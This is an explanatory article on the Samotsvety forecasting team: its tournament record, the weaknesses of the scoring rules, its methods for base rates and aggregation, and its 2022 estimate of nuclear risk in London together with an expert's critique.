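# Samotsvety: the forecasting team's record and methods, and Nuño Sempere's role

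## The team's origins and its tournament results

Samotsvety is a group of about fifteen people who forecast world events, from wars to advances in artificial intelligence. Its members made their reputation in forecasting tournaments, where people give probabilities for future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The best-known team before them was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead. It won a tournament held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". A company, Good Judgment, now owns the trademark on that word and picks new superforecasters from a public site, Good Judgment Open.

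Samotsvety's main tournament was CSET-Foretell, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2020. The platform later passed to a University of Maryland laboratory, which ran it as INFER, and then to RAND, the policy research organisation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed it. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made forecasts and the organisers scored 298 questions.

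### Founders and members

According to the entry *Samotsvety Forecasting* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland did most to start the group. The three competed as a team in Foretell's first season, from February 2020 to March 2021. They named the team after a Soviet rock band, and its website still opens with a joke about people confusing the two.

Sempere, who is Spanish, studied mathematics and philosophy, dropped out, and held a summer fellowship in 2020 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. According to Sempere, a research post at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute followed, which included building Metaforecast, a search tool for predictions from many platforms. Sempere also writes a newsletter on forecasting and now runs Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks.

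By September 2022 the team had grown from three members to fifteen. Its list from that month includes Molly Hickman, who also describes herself as a member in *How Not To Predict The Future*. Hickman had worked on the evaluation side of crowd-forecasting projects and had competed against the founders on Foretell. She finished eighth in the first season, just behind them, and overtook at least one of them in the second. Among the other members, Juan Cambeiro, a student of epidemiology, had won an IARPA tournament on Covid-19, and Pablo Stafforini, a philosopher by training, had won two contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. The team's current list has sixteen names.

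### How the platform kept score

A Brier score measures the squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, so lower is better. Honner (2023) explains in *The Brier Score* that a 70% forecast of rain is two forecasts, 70% for rain and 30% for no rain, and the score adds the squared errors of both. If a yes/no question resolves yes, a forecaster who gave yes 80% was off by 0.2 on both yes and no, and scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A crowd at 60% was off by 0.4 on both and scores 0.32. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

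Foretell ranked people by the relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's. A forecaster who scores 0.08 when the crowd scores 0.32 gets -0.24, and a negative result is better than the crowd's. Foretell compared the two scores on each day the forecaster had a live forecast. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, say that platforms of this type add up the daily differences and divide by the number of days the question was open. Someone who held a lead of -0.24 from the first day would therefore score -0.24 on the question, while someone who arrived halfway through would score -0.12. Foretell then added up the results of all questions. A season's total therefore combines accuracy, promptness and the number of questions answered, and nobody can convert it into an average error per question without knowing that number.

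How the platform scored a team is less clear, because neither INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) nor the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives a formula. The platform cannot have simply added the members' scores. Hickman placed eighth in the first season with a score of -0.529, so the three founders above her each scored -0.529 or better, and their scores would have added up to -1.587 or better. Their team score was -0.912. Either an average of the members' scores or a score for the team's combined forecast would fit.

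### The results

Samotsvety reports that it finished first in both opening seasons. The table shows the current figures next to those from an older version of Samotsvety's page, whose profiles date from September 2022. The numbers of ranked individuals come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second team | "Pro Forecasters" | Individuals ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | -0.912 | -0.062 | not given | 152 |
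| 2021, older page | -2.43 | -1.039 | 0.064 | 397 |
| 2021, current page | -3.259 | -0.889 | -0.267 | 397 |

The most quoted description of the team is based on the older figures for 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage that appears in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, repeated the team's statement that it was "around twice as good" as the next-best team. On the current figures, the ratio is closer to four. Neither ratio means much, because zero on this scale is the crowd's level. In 2020 the ratio was almost fifteen to one only because the second team barely beat the crowd. The difference between the two teams' scores is more informative. It was 0.85 in 2020 and either 1.39 or 2.37 in 2021, depending on which figures are used.

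The team has not explained the revision. INFER updated its team rankings whenever it scored a question, and some questions asked in 2021 stayed open for years, so late results probably changed the totals, which would explain why all three groups' scores changed. A change in the team's membership may also have contributed, since the current page lists four individual places for 2021 (first, second, fourth and fifth) and the older one listed three.

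The individual ranks for 2020 also conflict. The team's summary lists the founders fifth, sixth and seventh, but Lifland's profile on the same page, dated February 2024, lists him first in both seasons. Late scoring could have raised Lifland's rank after the summary was written. In either version, all three founders finished in the top seven.

The team says that it "still" holds first place for 2022 despite taking part less. The same sentence appeared on the older page, when the season had more than three months left, so it is weak evidence of the final result. The evidence for the all-time ranking is stronger. Samotsvety members held the top four places on 15 September 2022 and still did in early 2024, when Dylan Matthews profiled the group for Vox. In the extract reprinted in (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it's about the future*, Matthews adds that the gap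 between fourth and fifth was wider than the gap between fifth and tenth.

The founders also did well on Good Judgment Open, a separate platform. As of May 2023, Yagudin's Brier score was 0.185 against a median of 0.275, Sempere's was 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland's was 0.23 against 0.301. In September 2022, the team ranked fourth on Insight Prediction, a young betting market, because of one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine. Since that ranking depended on a single event, it is better evidence of the team's willingness to back its view with money than of its general accuracy.

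### Luck, effort and the strength of the field

Atanasov (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, defines forecasting skill as consistently strong relative performance over many questions, because luck matters less over a long run. The platform scored about 43 questions in an average season, which is enough to be informative, but a few good forecasts can still improve a total considerably. On the leaderboard in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, one forecaster reached -0.76 on a single question and another -0.82 on two. Samotsvety's score for 2020 is not much better. Its score for 2021 is harder to attribute to luck, since a forecaster can gain at most 2 on one question.

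The better argument against luck is that the founders repeated their success. If ranks were random, three particular people would all finish in the top seven of 152 about once in 16,000 tries. But that figure overstates the case against luck because it treats the three forecasters' results as independent. They met regularly to discuss the questions, so when one was right the others tended to be right too.

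Effort also helps explain Samotsvety's lead. INFER asked its volunteers for several minutes a week, and its crowd forecast was at first a plain average of everyone's numbers. A group that worked hard on each question could do much better than such a crowd. The Pro Forecasters are a tougher comparison because, at least under the 2024 rules, RAND chose them for their track records and paid them a monthly stipend. In 2021 they finished close to the crowd's level on both versions of the figures, far behind Samotsvety.

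### Incentives in the scoring rules

Sempere knew the weak points of these scoring rules while he was competing under them. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere 2020), which he wrote with the forecaster Alex Lawsen, appeared on 10 November 2020, in the middle of Foretell's first season. The two later expanded it into the 2021 paper.

If a platform rewards a low average Brier score, forecasters do best to avoid uncertain questions, even when they know the exact probability. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of q has an expected score of 2q(1 - q), which is highest, and therefore worst, at 50%. Sempere's average is 0.206, so he should expect it to get worse with any question whose true probability lies between about 12% and 88%. This problem applies to the Good Judgment Open averages, though comparing them with the median removes some of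 the effect.

Foretell's running total mostly avoids this problem, because even a small improvement on the crowd adds to it. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the platform, wrote in a reply to Sempere that the rule draws people to questions where they can improve the crowd's forecast. But the rule gives almost no credit for accuracy about unlikely events. One participant in the same discussion gave the example of China's Three Gorges Dam failing by a certain date. If the crowd's forecast is 3% and the dam holds, a forecaster who said 0% gains 0.0018. The team's totals therefore contain very little information about how well it can tell a 3% risk from a negligible one.

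Forecasters may also have earned points by copying the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80% and the event happens. They score 0.72 and 0.08, an average of 0.40, while their combined forecast of 60% scores 0.32 (lower scores are better). Sempere and Lawsen show that if the platform compares each person with the average of individual scores, anyone who enters the crowd's forecast can expect to gain. Part of any high total would then be a reward for answering many questions. The Cultivate Labs developer said that copying the crowd brought the same result as not forecasting, which is true if the benchmark is the score of the crowd's combined forecast.

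The most serious flaw concerns time. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The plain Brier score is proper, but Sempere and Lawsen prove that the time-weighted version on Foretell and Good Judgment Open was not. Their example is an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks; otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks count as its whole life, for a penalty of (1 - p)². If it does not, they count for only 2/52 of the score, for a penalty of p² × 2/52. (This counts one side of the forecast; counting both doubles everything.) The expected penalty is

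0.1 × (1 - p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

and it is smallest when p is about 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% does best to say 74%. The remedy is to weight each question by the share of its scheduled life that has actually passed, as Metaculus does.

This flaw is relevant to Samotsvety because the paper's example of a forecaster chasing points is Yagudin. The question was whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before January 2025. Yagudin commented that a yes would earn "a lot of points", while a no would probably come only years later, when the score would no longer matter to him. According to a footnote, one of the paper's two authors was on a team with Yagudin but did not share this attitude "to such an extent".

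Nobody has published a count of how many of the team's forecasts followed this logic. In the example, forecasting 74% instead of 10% improves the expected two-sided score by about 0.11. At that rate, the whole team would have needed about twenty questions that extreme, roughly half an average season's worth, to produce its 2021 lead of 2.37. The flaw could have widened the lead, but it is unlikely to have created it.

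Prizes for the top few places create a different incentive, because a bold forecast raises the chance of an outstanding result. In simulations of a five-question tournament with 30 other players, Sempere and Lawsen found that a perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly and 17.3% when distorting two answers. The incentive to distort a single answer shrank sharply after about ten questions, so it should matter little over a full season.

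Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Lewis, a Samotsvety member, notes in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2023) that a contest over rank is zero-sum, which gives forecasters a reason to keep good reasoning secret. Sempere and Lawsen expected that generous forecasters might come to share information only among themselves, as a private team does. The team's lead over people working alone is real, but some of it comes from pooling research that the others did not have.

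### The comparison with superforecasters

Lifland has argued that Samotsvety is more accurate than superforecasters, probably most of all on AI. The main evidence was the INFER leaderboard, where the three founders held three of the top four places and no superforecaster ranked above them. Lifland also cited two cases. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters gave an 84% chance of no invasion, and Lifland gave 55%. During the Delta wave of Covid-19, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that average daily cases would pass 140,000 and a 2% chance that they would pass 210,000. The peak was about 150,000.

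The two cases are weak evidence. On Ukraine, Lifland's Brier score works out at about 0.61, much better than the superforecasters' 1.41, but both thought an invasion less likely than not. Another forecaster objected that anyone who looks only for obvious mistakes will find some in any group's record, and that a fair test would fix the questions in advance. A superforecaster agreed that colleagues sometimes try less hard than they could, because they aren't rewarded for studying every question in depth. The same person thought that Samotsvety had less diversity and cruder methods of combining forecasts than Good Judgment, but that effort mattered more than either.

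Other evidence points to a smaller gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* noted that Lifland's accuracy on Metaculus was comparable to that of the community's combined forecast, which is impressive for one person but does not show that he outperformed the community. The two groups also overlap, as Samotsvety now marks eight of its sixteen members as superforecasters. On Good Judgment Open, those eight have Brier scores between 0.63 and 0.82 times the median, with an average of 0.73. The three founders, who are not marked as superforecasters, range from 0.67 to 0.76 and average 0.71. They answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but on that platform the founders look about as accurate as good superforecasters, not clearly better. Lifland accepted the case for questions chosen in advance and said that a tournament between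 Samotsvety and the superforecasters would be welcome.

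## How members work on a question, and why Sempere thinks the team helps

In November 2020, when Sempere was at the top of Foretell's leaderboard, he described the founders' routine to Vanessa Pineda of Cultivate Labs, who reported it in *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (2020). Each week, Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland picked two questions and researched them separately, so each formed an opinion before hearing the others'. They rarely arrived at the same probability, and they spent about an hour on Sundays arguing over the differences.

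By February 2024, when Vox published Dylan Matthews's profile, the meeting had grown and moved to Saturdays. Members also talked on Slack during the week, but Matthews calls the Saturday meetings "the heart of the group" in the extract that (Roughly) Daily reprints. Sempere led the meeting Matthews attended, where everyone estimated the chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. The estimates ranged from 8% to 24%, and Sempere then asked Matthews for his own.

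### Base rates, and what to use without one

Sempere told Pineda that he starts with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. He then looks for anything that makes the case unusual, such as details of a country's politics. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the general record the "outside view" and the details of the case the "inside view". Forecasters start with the outside view because people tend to give the details too much weight.

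When a question has no useful history, Sempere likes two simple formulas. One, the ignorance prior, spreads the probability evenly over all the options, so each of four candidates gets 25%. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how the forecaster lists the options. "Yes" gets 50% against a single "no", but only 33% if the forecaster splits "no" into two outcomes.

If an event has not happened in n past periods, Laplace's rule puts its chance of happening in the next period at 1/(n+2). The rule follows from treating every possible frequency, from never to always, as equally likely at the start, then updating on the n periods without the event. With no history, n is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, the same as the ignorance prior for a yes/no question.

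Pineda gives the rule as 1/(n+1). After four weeks without an event, that version gives a 20% chance of one in the fifth week, while the standard rule gives about 17%. Pineda's version also makes an event certain when there is no history, which cannot be right. Otherwise it is a reasonable approximation, because the standard rule's answer gets closer to 20% as the unit of time shrinks from weeks to days, hours or minutes.

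Sempere's own code uses n+2. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) published an estimate of the nuclear risk to people in London, along with a short program by Sempere. The program counts 69 years, from 1953 to 2022, without a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO:

1/(69 + 2) = 1/71, or about 1.41% a year

1 - (1 - 1/71)^(1/12), or about 0.12% a month

Sempere then halves the monthly figure to about 0.06%, commenting that "Laplace tends to overestimate stuff". The start date is slightly off, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but correcting it would only lower the annual figure to 1.33%, a much smaller change than the halving. There is good reason to go lower, because the rule starts by assuming a 50% chance of nuclear war each year, and 69 years without one do not fully offset that assumption. But Sempere doesn't explain why he chose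 a half instead of a third or a tenth, so this step is a judgement. His list of writings, *Forecasting*, includes a later experiment, from January 2023, on how the rule performs against real events.

### Adjusting and updating

Sempere told Pineda that he updated his forecasts about once a week. Many of the changes were smaller than five percentage points, and a couple were larger than ten. Pineda warns that a jump from 40% to 80% can be a sign that the forecaster is overreacting to the latest news.

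Hickman gives the example of an INFER question on whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. In February the ruling junta posted new election rules and announced tests of voting machines. Some forecasters doubled their probabilities, and the crowd's forecast rose from 35% to 58% in under four weeks. No other signs of an election followed, and by December the forecast was close to zero. Chinmay Ingalagavi, a Samotsvety member, told Hickman that when everyone else is making large changes, it is easy to forget how much of the news your earlier forecast had already taken into account.

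Members also break questions into parts, which can go wrong too. In September 2022 Hickman listed all the ways Xi Jinping could stop being general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, gave each a small probability, and calculated a 72% chance that none of them would happen. The crowd gave Xi a 94% chance of keeping the post, and he kept it. About 33 independent risks of 1% each are enough to lower a probability from 100% to 72%, and a forecaster can always think of more. Hickman now advises trying several ways of dividing a question and distrusting a result that feels wrong.

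### Moore v. Harper from start to finish

The team's most detailed account of a single forecast is about a US Supreme Court case. North Carolina's legislature had drawn a congressional map that would probably have given Republicans 9 or 10 of 14 seats in a state that splits its vote about evenly. The state's supreme court struck the map down, and a lower court replaced it for the 2022 election. Timothy Moore, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, appealed, arguing that the US Constitution gives state legislatures power over federal elections that state courts cannot override in this way.

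Samotsvety's *1-Year Post-mortem Analysis* (2023) contains a forecast and a later review of it. The acknowledgments name Greg Justice, a team member, as the author, working with the forecaster @belikewater, although the website's feed credits Sempere with every post. Yagudin set up the collaboration, Sempere gave feedback and helped edit, and other members contributed forecasts.

The question was whether the Supreme Court, if it ruled at all, would find that North Carolina's courts had been wrong to strike down or replace the map. Greg Justice began with a base rate. The Court overturns 76% of the state court decisions it reviews, largely because it picks cases in order to correct them. He then assessed each justice from their past opinions and their questions at the hearing. Three conservatives, Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch, looked almost certain to rule against the state court, so Moore needed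 two more votes. The forecast gave Kavanaugh an 85% chance of ruling that way, Roberts 70% and Barrett 60%. If the three decide independently, the chance of at least two such votes is 81%. This was close to the base rate, so the two methods seemed to confirm each other.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Moore v. Harper* on 27 June 2023 that state legislatures remain subject to review by state courts. It declined to decide whether North Carolina's court had gone too far. An 81% forecast of the wrong outcome has a Brier score of 1.31. Using the base rate alone would have given 1.16, so months of research made the forecast slightly worse.

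In the review, Greg Justice rejects the excuse that a 19% chance sometimes comes up, because a forecaster who always reasons that way can never be wrong. A different base rate from the same general statistics would not have helped. The Court had upheld lower courts in 25% of closely divided cases and 22% of civil rights cases, and the average of four alternatives was 26%, close to the 24% implied by the original figure. But this case had a feature that was rare in the Court's past cases and strongly affected the outcome. A ruling for Moore would have been unusually disruptive, and the justices had spent much of the hearing on how hard it would be to write a clear rule. The forecast concentrated on the justices' ideology and gave too little weight to that practical problem. Greg Justice also admits growing more confident as the research accumulated, although little of it concerned how the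 justices would judge this particular state court.

Another weakness in the arithmetic, which the review does not cover, is that it treated the votes of Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett as independent, although the three had heard the same arguments and shared the same doubts. All three joined the majority, which had only a 1.8% chance (0.15 × 0.30 × 0.40) on the forecast's numbers. If their votes had been as closely linked as the forecast's probabilities allowed, so that anything that persuaded Barrett also persuaded Roberts and Kavanaugh, the chance of losing all three would have been 15%, and the chance of winning at least two would have been 70% instead of 81%.

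One bad result is not a reason to give up base rates. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, summarises what Tetlock's team learned from its tournament. Trained forecasters recorded which techniques they used for each answer. Answers that used comparison classes, another name for base rates, had an average Brier score of 0.17, while the next-best technique averaged 0.26. Forecasters may have used comparison classes mostly on easier questions, so the technique probably does not explain the whole difference. Answers that drew on post-mortems tended to be less accurate.

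### What Sempere has said about teamwork

Sempere has said little about why a team should do better than its members. He described the Sunday meetings to Pineda, but it was Pineda who suggested that they improved his accuracy. None of the titles in Sempere's list of forecasting writings is about teamwork. His paper with Lawsen comes closest, arguing that competition discourages people from sharing information. That is a reason to form a team, but it does not explain what the discussions add.

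Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel funding memo* (2024) asked for money for Sentinel, whose four forecasters were all Samotsvety members. When a supporter called Samotsvety the best forecasting team in the world, someone who appears to be Sempere replied that this was "overstated", named three other strong groups, and said that "the advantage we have over them is focus".

After the June 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran, Rai Sur, Sentinel's other founder, asked three of its forecasters for the chance that Iran's regime would fall by the end of the year. In the transcript Sur published in *The Sentinel Podcast*, Sempere said 25%, Vidur Kapur 15%, and a third forecaster, Lisa, 60% to 70%. Sempere said he was confused because two forecasters he rated highly were so far apart, so he had gone back to the base rate. He counted regime changes in nearby countries over 25 years and estimated a rate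 of 2% to 4% a year. Kapur had a similar base rate, so the dispute was about how much to adjust it for recent events.

Lisa pointed to the killing of Iranian commanders, the rumours about Ayatollah Khamenei's health and the state of the economy. Sempere accepted much of this but asked why the regime would fall now rather than three years later. At the end he lowered his forecast to 20%, although in the AI-generated transcript he introduces it as a small increase. Sempere treated a colleague's disagreement as a reason to check his own reasoning, and the argument helped to separate how fragile the regime was from how soon it might fall. This is an inference from one conversation, and he has not put it forward as a theory.

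Lisa said, "We function better as a group", and added that their average usually beats individual forecasts. On this question, the regime survived the year. If Lisa's range counts as 65%, the average of the three opening forecasts was 35%, which scores 0.245. That is better than Lisa's score and the average of the three separate scores (0.338), but worse than Sempere's 0.125 or Kapur's 0.045.

Other people have explained the team's success differently. Yagudin has emphasised individual judgement, telling Hickman that getting good at forecasting means "feeling epistemic feelings with more nuance" and the German magazine Spektrum that one small observation often outweighs a thousand facts. Hickman emphasises practice, and says that good arguments between forecasters are often about how to divide up a question. In a passage from the Vox profile that Samotsvety quotes, Jason Matheny, who funded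 forecasting research at IARPA and later ran RAND, praised the team's accuracy and its habit of scoring itself, which he called "really rare institutionally".

### Research on forecasting teams

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that teamwork helps than anything Samotsvety's members have said. It used data on 982 volunteers from the IARPA tournament, whose organisers had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. The teams were more accurate than people working alone, even though random assignment meant they did not start with better forecasters. The researchers reached the same conclusion with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, who should otherwise be much alike.

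They also analysed what team members wrote to each other. Teams that cooperated more were more accurate, as were teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. This evidence is weaker, because nobody assigned teams to be cooperative, and accurate people may find it easier to cooperate. Still, the description fits Samotsvety, whose members bring numbers to a meeting and explain them.

Teams can also make errors worse. Horowitz and colleagues cite a review in which groups were more prone to bias than individuals in most experiments, and they expect stable teams to be especially tempted to put harmony ahead of accuracy. Samotsvety is a stable team of friends. Researching questions separately should help, but it cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. Several members contributed to the Moore v. Harper forecast, and the result was still 81%.

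The size of the benefit is harder to establish. AI Impacts places teamwork fourth in a rough ranking of factors associated with accuracy, behind past performance, frequent updating and time spent thinking. The Good Judgment Project beat a control group by more than 60%, but that figure also includes the effects of selection, training and the formula that combined the forecasts. Some of the benefit may come from pooling information, which doesn't require a meeting. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said the project's teams and its prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, performed about equally well.

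### Recruiting people who were already accurate

Samotsvety's later members include people who already had strong records, such as Hickman, Cambeiro and Stafforini. Good forecasters tend to stay good. AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status. At that correlation, someone two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. A team that recruited such people but never met could therefore expect to keep roughly two-thirds of their lead over the average forecaster. Some of the volunteers in the data worked in teams, so the correlation may be different for people working alone.

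Tetlock told the Edge class that better recruits helped the Good Judgment Project but were not "the biggest factor". He also credited the project's training and its guidance on how to disagree. But he was comparing his project with rival research teams that had recruited volunteers too. Samotsvety's lead was over a public crowd, so selection probably explains more of its lead than of the Good Judgment Project's.

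The team's effect is almost impossible to separate from the founders' own ability, because they have no results on Foretell from before they became a team. Their high individual ranks do not show how they would have done alone. At two questions a week, they could have discussed as many questions in about five months as the platform scored in an average season. The closest thing to a comparison is Hickman's first-season result, which suggests that a talented person outside the team could come close to the founders. The meetings may also have helped by making each founder do the research every week, so the benefit may have come from this effort as much as from discussion.

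Samotsvety could measure the value of its discussions directly by comparing the accuracy of members' forecasts before and after a meeting. It has not published such a comparison.

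## How forecasts are combined: the nuclear risk estimates of 2022

Samotsvety's members often still disagree after a discussion, so the team needs a way to turn several probabilities into one aggregate. In its nuclear forecasts of 2022 it used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the steps are:

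oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 - pᵢ)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O/(1 + O)

Here O is the combined odds and P the combined probability.

The Taiwan forecasts in Matthews's Vox profile give an example. In the (Roughly) Daily extract, Sempere and Chinmay Ingalagavi each said 8%, Greg Justice 17%, Lisa Murillo 15% to 20%, and a member who asked not to be named 24%. With Murillo at 17.5%, the five odds are 0.087, 0.087, 0.205, 0.212 and 0.316. Their product is about 0.000104, and its fifth root, the geometric mean of the odds, is 0.160. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.160/1.160, or 13.8%. A plain average of the probabilities gives 14.9%. This calculation is an illustration, and the team did not publish the result.

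### Reasons for and against the method

The two methods nearly agree on Taiwan because all five answers are fairly close together. They differ more when someone gives a very low probability. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 1 in 1,000. The plain average is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%. If the second forecaster instead says 1 in 10,000, which is a much stronger claim, the plain average is still about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 0.5%. If the second forecaster has good reasons for such confidence, the plain average loses most of that information.

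The geometric mean of odds also fits the way new evidence works, which is by multiplying the odds. If all the forecasters agree that some piece of news doubles the odds of war, their combined odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether they combine their numbers before or after the news. A plain average of probabilities doesn't have this property. In tests on resolved forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has also usually scored slightly better.

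*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against using the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. It considers a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the answer is the plain average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The objection matters most when someone has to act on the number. If one credible forecaster sees a 10% chance of disaster, that is a reason to take precautions, and another forecaster's extreme confidence that it won't happen should not cancel it.

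### The March forecast

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the team published its forecast of the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London within a month. Eight forecasters took part. Five were from Samotsvety: Sempere, Yagudin, Lifland, Cambeiro and Jonathan Mann. They split the question into four parts, adapting an earlier analysis by Jacob Hilton, and their aggregates were:

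- a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person
- an 18% chance that, after such an exchange, a nuclear weapon would hit London
- a 25% chance that a well-informed resident would not have left in time
- a 78% chance that someone still there would die

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.0000235

This is 23.5 micromorts (a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying). The published figure is 24, presumably because the team multiplied the numbers before rounding them. For someone with 50 years left to live, a risk of 24 micromorts means an expected loss of about ten hours of life. The team did not recommend leaving, since most people would lose more than ten hours to missed work and the trouble of moving.

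Some readers thought 0.067% was far too low for a month with a major war next to NATO. One forecaster explained in the comments that he had started from a risk of about 0.1% a year and raised it tenfold for the crisis. Sempere's calculation from Laplace's rule gave a similar monthly figure, 0.06%. Yagudin argued that a much larger increase made no sense because the long-run average already includes the dangerous periods. If a crisis like this one had at least a 10% chance of occurring, the risk during it can be at most ten times the average. This argument limits how far a forecaster should move from the base rate, but doesn't help determine the base rate itself, which is harder.

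The team offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 on its estimate after a suggestion that the true risk was up to a hundred times higher. A bet on nuclear war can work if the person who doubts war will happen pays at once and the other person repays with interest if it doesn't. At those odds, the offer was a good test of the hundredfold claim, which implied a 6.7% chance, but not of the more plausible claim that the team's estimate was ten times too low.

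Lifland thought that claim had perhaps a 25% chance of being true, including a 5% chance that the estimate was a hundred times too low. A commenter pointed out that these doubts should have raised the estimate almost eightfold. If the published estimate is X, then 0.75X + 0.20 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X comes to 7.75X. Lifland replied that he had been too unsure of the estimate, cut the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%, and concluded that his estimate should roughly double.

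### Why the team dropped the extremes

The estimate of 24 micromorts excludes the highest and lowest forecasts. The remaining forecasts ranged from 7 to 61. With all forecasts included, the range was 0.0001 to 112.5 and the aggregate was 3.1.

A single near-zero answer can sharply lower a geometric mean because the answers are multiplied together. Suppose one of eight forecasters changes an answer from 7 micromorts to 0.0001. The product of the eight answers falls by a factor of 70,000, and the geometric mean, which is the eighth root of that product, falls by a factor of about 4. A plain average would fall by less than one micromort. A forecaster who is extremely sure that something won't happen therefore has great influence on the aggregate, even though few people can tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten billion.

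The team dropped extreme forecasts separately for each part of the question. Sempere, for example, gave London a 5% chance of being hit after a nuclear exchange, partly because he thought missile defences might stop the attack. A commenter who knew more about those defences persuaded him to raise this to 8% or 10%. The aggregate did not change, because his original forecast was the lowest and the team had already dropped it.

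Removing one answer from each end raised the estimate almost eightfold, even though the rule treats both ends alike. The stated reason, "the extremity of outliers", suggests that the team chose the rule after seeing the answers. The choice was sensible because 0.0001 micromorts is hard to defend, but it changed the result about as much as any argument about Russia or NATO could have.

### Scoblic's critique

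On 26 March, J. Peter Scoblic reviewed the forecast part by part in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (2022). Scoblic, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, had worked on the New START arms control treaty for the US Senate's foreign relations committee. His editor, Josh Rosenberg, was working with Tetlock's research team and wanted to see what subject experts and general forecasters could learn from each other.

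| Part of the question | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| Weapon hits London, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Informed resident does not leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of people killed | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Scoblic called his result an order of magnitude higher, and on these figures it is about fifteen times higher. His estimate is 370 micromorts, or an expected loss of almost a week of life.

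He objected to the first number because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no good base rate for one. He preferred to start with conventional war between NATO and Russia, because there have been many occasions when the two sides came close to fighting and held back. He gave such a war a 5% chance of starting within a year and a 25% chance of turning nuclear. Multiplying the two gives a 1.25% chance of nuclear war per year, or about 0.10% per month.

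Scoblic also thought the team's reasons for optimism were poor. It had set its base rate below an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year, citing new methods of de-escalation since the Cold War. But the source it linked to was a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. Scoblic would have gone up to 0.65%, because several arms control treaties had collapsed and the United States and Russia were both developing smaller nuclear weapons that leaders might be more willing to use.

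The largest disagreement was about escalation. The forecast gave an 18% chance of a strike on London once Russia and NATO had used nuclear weapons on each other. Scoblic thought this was a confident answer to an open question, because strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could stop a nuclear war at that point. Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres, and London is the capital of a nuclear power. He also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. Scoblic considered a 50% chance of a strike on London reasonable and settled on 65%.

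His doubts about escalation also affected his view of evacuation. If a nuclear war in Europe spreads quickly, residents will have little time to leave, and many will try to do so at once. He reached the same 78% for deaths, although he had first assumed a single small weapon, which he thought would kill about 8% of the people in central London.

### The team's reply

Yagudin and Sempere answered that two factors explained the gap, one of which was evacuation. They said their readers would leave early, and pointed to a list of warning signs that one reader, Robert Wiblin, had drawn up for leaving London. Scoblic accepted much of this. He had taken the question to be about people who left only after the nuclear exchange began, and he agreed that people who left earlier would have a better chance of surviving. He still wondered how many would really go, and whether they would stay away for months.

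Replacing Scoblic's 70% with the team's 25% lowers his estimate to about 130 micromorts. Yagudin and Sempere said that this brought it within the range of their own forecasters' estimates, but it is slightly above the highest published one, 112.5 micromorts.

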